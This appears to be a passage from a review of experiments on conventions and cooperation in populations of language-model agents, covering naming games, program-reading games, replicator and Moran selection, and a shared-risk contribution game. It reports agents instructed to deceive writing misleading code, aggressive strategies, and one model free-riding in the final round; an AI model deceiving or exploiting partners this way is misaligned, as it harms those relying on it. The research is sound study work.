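The agents began to treat the two letters differently in the third meeting, after two mismatches. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, but one that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45% of the time. Across the eight most likely histories, agents now chose M 56% of the time. In the driving-side model, a population that starts at 56% passes 99% in the fifth round.

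The two letters have equal payoffs but unequal basins of attraction. The favoured letter has the larger basin, as driving on the left would if it had a payoff of 2 and driving on the right had a payoff of 1, but agents gain nothing extra by choosing that letter. Copies of one model share whatever makes a letter stand out to them, much as Lewis thought people share a sense of what is salient.

Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, which can emerge even when individual agents have none. That is true of agents with no history, but the lopsided response to two mismatches is a property of the individual agent, and testing a single agent with the right history would reveal it. It is hard to know which histories to try, because there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible histories with two letters and a memory of five meetings, and ten billion with ten letters. Interactions within the group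 determine which of them occur. Llama 3.1 agents slightly preferred Q after one meeting, so a test that stopped there would have predicted the wrong winner.

Training a model to follow instructions doesn't seem to be the cause. Ashery and colleagues repeated the test on a version of Llama 3.1 without that training. The model had almost no initial preference between two random strings of characters, but after one meeting it chose one of them 63% of the time.

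Some preferences are visible from the start. When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A, and the population settled on it. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test groups of agents as well as single ones. A developer who had tested only single agents without a history would have expected Q and M to do equally well.

### How many committed agents overturn a convention?

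Ashery and colleagues then gave every agent a memory full of successes with one letter, and introduced agents that always chose the other letter. They looked for the smallest group of these committed agents that could get all the others to switch to their letter.

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
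| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three meetings and their figures come from three runs instead of ten.

In the driving-side model, a committed group would need to be more than half of the population to change the convention, because otherwise the other drivers still do better on the established side. A smaller group can be enough when agents have short memories. Suppose that each agent says the letter that most of its last five partners chose. If 20% of the population always says Q and everyone else starts with M, about 6% of the others will have heard Q from at least three of their last five partners. They switch, so about 25% of the population now says Q, and soon 10% of the others are hearing mostly Q. This continues until everyone has switched. In a large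 population, a committed share of about 17% is enough to cause this.

Claude's threshold of 21% is close to this, and to the 25% that experiments with people in similar games support. But a rule that only counts what partners said would give the same threshold for both letters, and three of the four models had very different thresholds for the two. With Llama 3.1, agents who had only ever succeeded with Q abandoned it even when there were no committed agents. Q was therefore not a stable convention for them, although a population that always says Q is in a strict equilibrium under the game's payoffs.

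The three-strategy demand game gave a threshold of one sixth for seeding a population with permanently fair agents. The naming-game results suggest that the threshold in practice also depends on which model the other agents run on and which norm they already have. Ashery and colleagues point out that outsiders could exploit the same tipping points to impose a norm. Their figures are a poor guide to current agents, because all four models are now several generations old and every population consisted of copies of a single model.

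### Agents that read each other's programs

Danielson's cooperative programs could inspect a partner's strategy before moving. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing whether language models can do this. They showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate ten times in a row with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

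Copies of Kimi K2, another language model, then wrote programs of their own. Two agents met for ten stages. In each stage, each agent wrote a program to play ten rounds on its behalf, and before the next stage it could read the other's program and revise its own. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped.

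In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over the ten stages as agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat. In a harder game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that are worth more to the other player, the programs mostly grew more complex. The programs read the opponent's code mainly in the first stage. After that, agents responded to what their opponents had done by rewriting their programs between stages. Only agents instructed to deceive often wrote code meant to mislead, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents.

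Up to this point the agents were changing their own behaviour, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then treated the three types as fixed, averaged the payoffs for each pairing, and applied the replicator dynamics. In the coin game, the pure payoff maximisers took over from every mixed starting point. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative population and the deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

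These results cover one model and two games, with ten runs for each pairing, but they are a reason not to read too much into the success of tit-for-tat. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can survive once it is common, but so can a population of agents trying to deceive each other.

### When selection favours cooperative models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, applied the replicator dynamics to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and the older or smaller GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The models, each instructed to maximise its own points, played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which each player is tempted to take advantage of the rest.

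When the models played each game only once, all but GPT-4o defected nearly always. Tewolde and colleagues then tried four changes to the rules that could make cooperation pay:

- the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time;
- players meet new partners each round but can see a record of what they did before;
- players can hand their decision to a mediator, whose rules everybody knows and which can take into account who else has done so;
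- players can sign contracts that make them pay each other depending on what they do.

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everybody defects and 1 means everybody cooperates. The second column is for an equal mix of the six models, and the third is for the mix after 1,000 steps of the discrete replicator dynamics.

| Rule | Equal mix | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
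| Repeated game | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Record of the partner's past moves | 0.32 | – |
| Record that also covers earlier partners | 0.23 | – |

Selection made outcomes slightly worse in one-shot games and much better under the other rules for which Tewolde and colleagues could calculate its effect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, an 80% chance of another round is high enough to turn the game into a stag hunt, so models that cooperate with cooperators spread once there are enough of them.

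Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each kind of rule, but they note that universal defection remains one too. The third column shows only one trajectory, which starts with equal shares of six models. A market that began with mostly defecting agents might have stayed that way.

Reputation did surprisingly little to increase cooperation. Hall expected cooperative agents to prosper if they could recognise each other, but these models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Giving them more information about past partners seemed to reduce cooperation further. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt as a check, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose stag, even though both players would have done better if both had chosen it.

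### Cooperative and aggressive strategies from the same model

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) studied selection within a model instead of between models. He asked each of four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He did this with three styles of prompt, for a total of twelve combinations of model and prompt.

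He then used a Moran process to simulate groups of twelve agents, each with one of the three attitudes. At each step, one agent reproduces and its copy replaces another agent. Agents that earn more are more likely to reproduce. The process continues until all twelve share an attitude. As a baseline, if payoffs made no difference, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its initial share.

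| Initial aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents | Chance of a move going wrong | Baseline for aggression | Runs in which aggression took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 33% | 2–27% |
| 4, 4, 4 | 10% | 33% | 14–40% |
| 8, 2, 2 | 0 | 67% | 12–65% |
| 8, 2, 2 | 10% | 67% | 52–77% |

The ranges cover the twelve combinations, with 500 runs of each. Without errors, aggression always did worse than the baseline, even when it started with two thirds of the population. For example, the cooperative strategies that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote with the simplest prompt earned 3.00 per round against each other and 1.07 against aggressive ones, while its aggressive strategies earned 1.08 against cooperative ones and 1.02 against each other. The cooperators evidently retaliated quickly, so there was little to gain from attacking them.

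Retaliation works less well when players make mistakes, because a slip looks like an attack. A 10% error rate made aggression more successful in all twelve combinations that began with equal numbers. When aggressive agents also began in the majority, they beat the baseline in three combinations according to the published figures, but only two according to the text.

Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its own strategies had a similar effect. Aggression took over in 2% of the balanced, error-free runs when Claude wrote its strategies from the simplest prompt, and in 23% after Claude revised them. The revised aggressive strategies earned 91% as much as the cooperative ones, up from 61% before the revision.

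The company that made the model was the best predictor of the outcome in Zúñiga Bolívar's data, but the two Google models also differed widely from each other. Each company's model also coded its own strategies, so poor programming could be mistaken for a difference in attitude. He never mixed strategies from different companies in one population. He also notes that Willis and colleagues, whose method he borrowed, later simulated hundreds of agents with a different rule of cultural change and found that newer models made outcomes worse. It isn't clear whether the population size or the rule explains the contrast.

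### Equal shares, whatever the stakes

The closest of these experiments to fair division is about sharing a cost. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave each of six players 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reached 120 units, the players kept what they had left. Otherwise, they all lost it with probability $p$.

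An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round, and each player keeps 20 if everyone contributes that share. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep $40(1-p)$, which is more than 20 whenever the risk $p$ is below one half. At a risk of 10%, for example, the expected amount is 36.

Groups of six copies of one model hardly responded to this difference in risk. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every risk above zero. A slightly different four also contributed when there was no risk and the money was wasted. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of the games at a risk of 90% and never at a risk of 10%.

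The instructions for these games gave players no goal. Huynh and colleagues then told the agents that only their own final payoff mattered, and used more neutral wording. The table shows the average contribution per player.

| Model | No risk, original instructions | No risk, told to maximise own payoff | 10% risk, told to maximise own payoff | 90% risk, told to maximise own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
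| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating the goal changed what most models did when there was no risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing its full share at high risk. Neutral wording alone made little difference. The effect of stating the goal may help explain why the models in Tewolde and colleagues' single games looked so selfish, since those models were also told to maximise their own points.

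A very cautious player might pay 20 units even at a risk of 10%, but caution can't explain paying when there is no risk. When Huynh and colleagues asked which choice had the higher expected payoff, several models answered correctly and then played as before. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the equal split may be a focal point, an answer that comes to mind because it stands out. They also cite evidence that language models cooperate more as the stakes rise in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the opposite of what evolutionary models predict.

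These agents share equally out of a habit they bring to the game, whereas in the replicator models equal division spreads because it earns higher payoffs. A habit that ignores the payoffs may be reassuring when they favour greed, but it is wasteful when there is nothing to protect and fragile when one partner behaves differently.

#### What one unreliable partner does

Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units per round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. If it does this in a group with five copies of Gemini, which contribute 2 in every round, the pool holds 108 units after nine rounds. The Gemini agents then add 10, which leaves the group 2 units short of the target of 120. Such groups reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, while groups made up only of Gemini agents always reached it.

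At a risk of 90%, the failure cuts each Gemini agent's expected savings from 20 units to 2. The Qwen agent kept 22 units, so its expected savings are 2.2. That is far less than the 20 it would have had by paying its last 2 units, but slightly more than its partners' savings, so whether selection rewards it depends on which agents it competes with.

Huynh and colleagues tested this by letting simulated agents switch to models that earned more. In a population of six, where all agents played in the same group, selection favoured Qwen. At a risk of 90%, groups reached the target 47% of the time under this selection, compared with 76% if one picked a model at random. In a population of 30, agents could also copy members of groups that had succeeded, and selection favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%. The switch from Qwen to Gemini came at a population of seven or eight. At a risk of 10%, selection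 favoured Qwen in both populations.

The replicator dynamics assumes a very large population, so it would not capture what happens in the population of six. A company that compares a few agents working on one shared task and keeps the highest earner could select the one that makes the task fail. But the result isn't fully robust, since the winners changed when Huynh and colleagues made selection weak or left out one of the models.

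### Bargaining and group labels

None of these experiments uses the demand game or gives agents visible group labels, so they don't test whether such labels would lead AI agents to unequal conventions, as labels do in simulations of greens and yellows. Ashery and colleagues name conventions about gender and race as a next step after letters. In their experiments, a slight asymmetry in how agents responded to failure was enough to decide which letter won. This could complicate a test with groups, because a similar asymmetry in how agents respond to a group could decide which group gets the larger share, even if the agents treat both groups alike at first.
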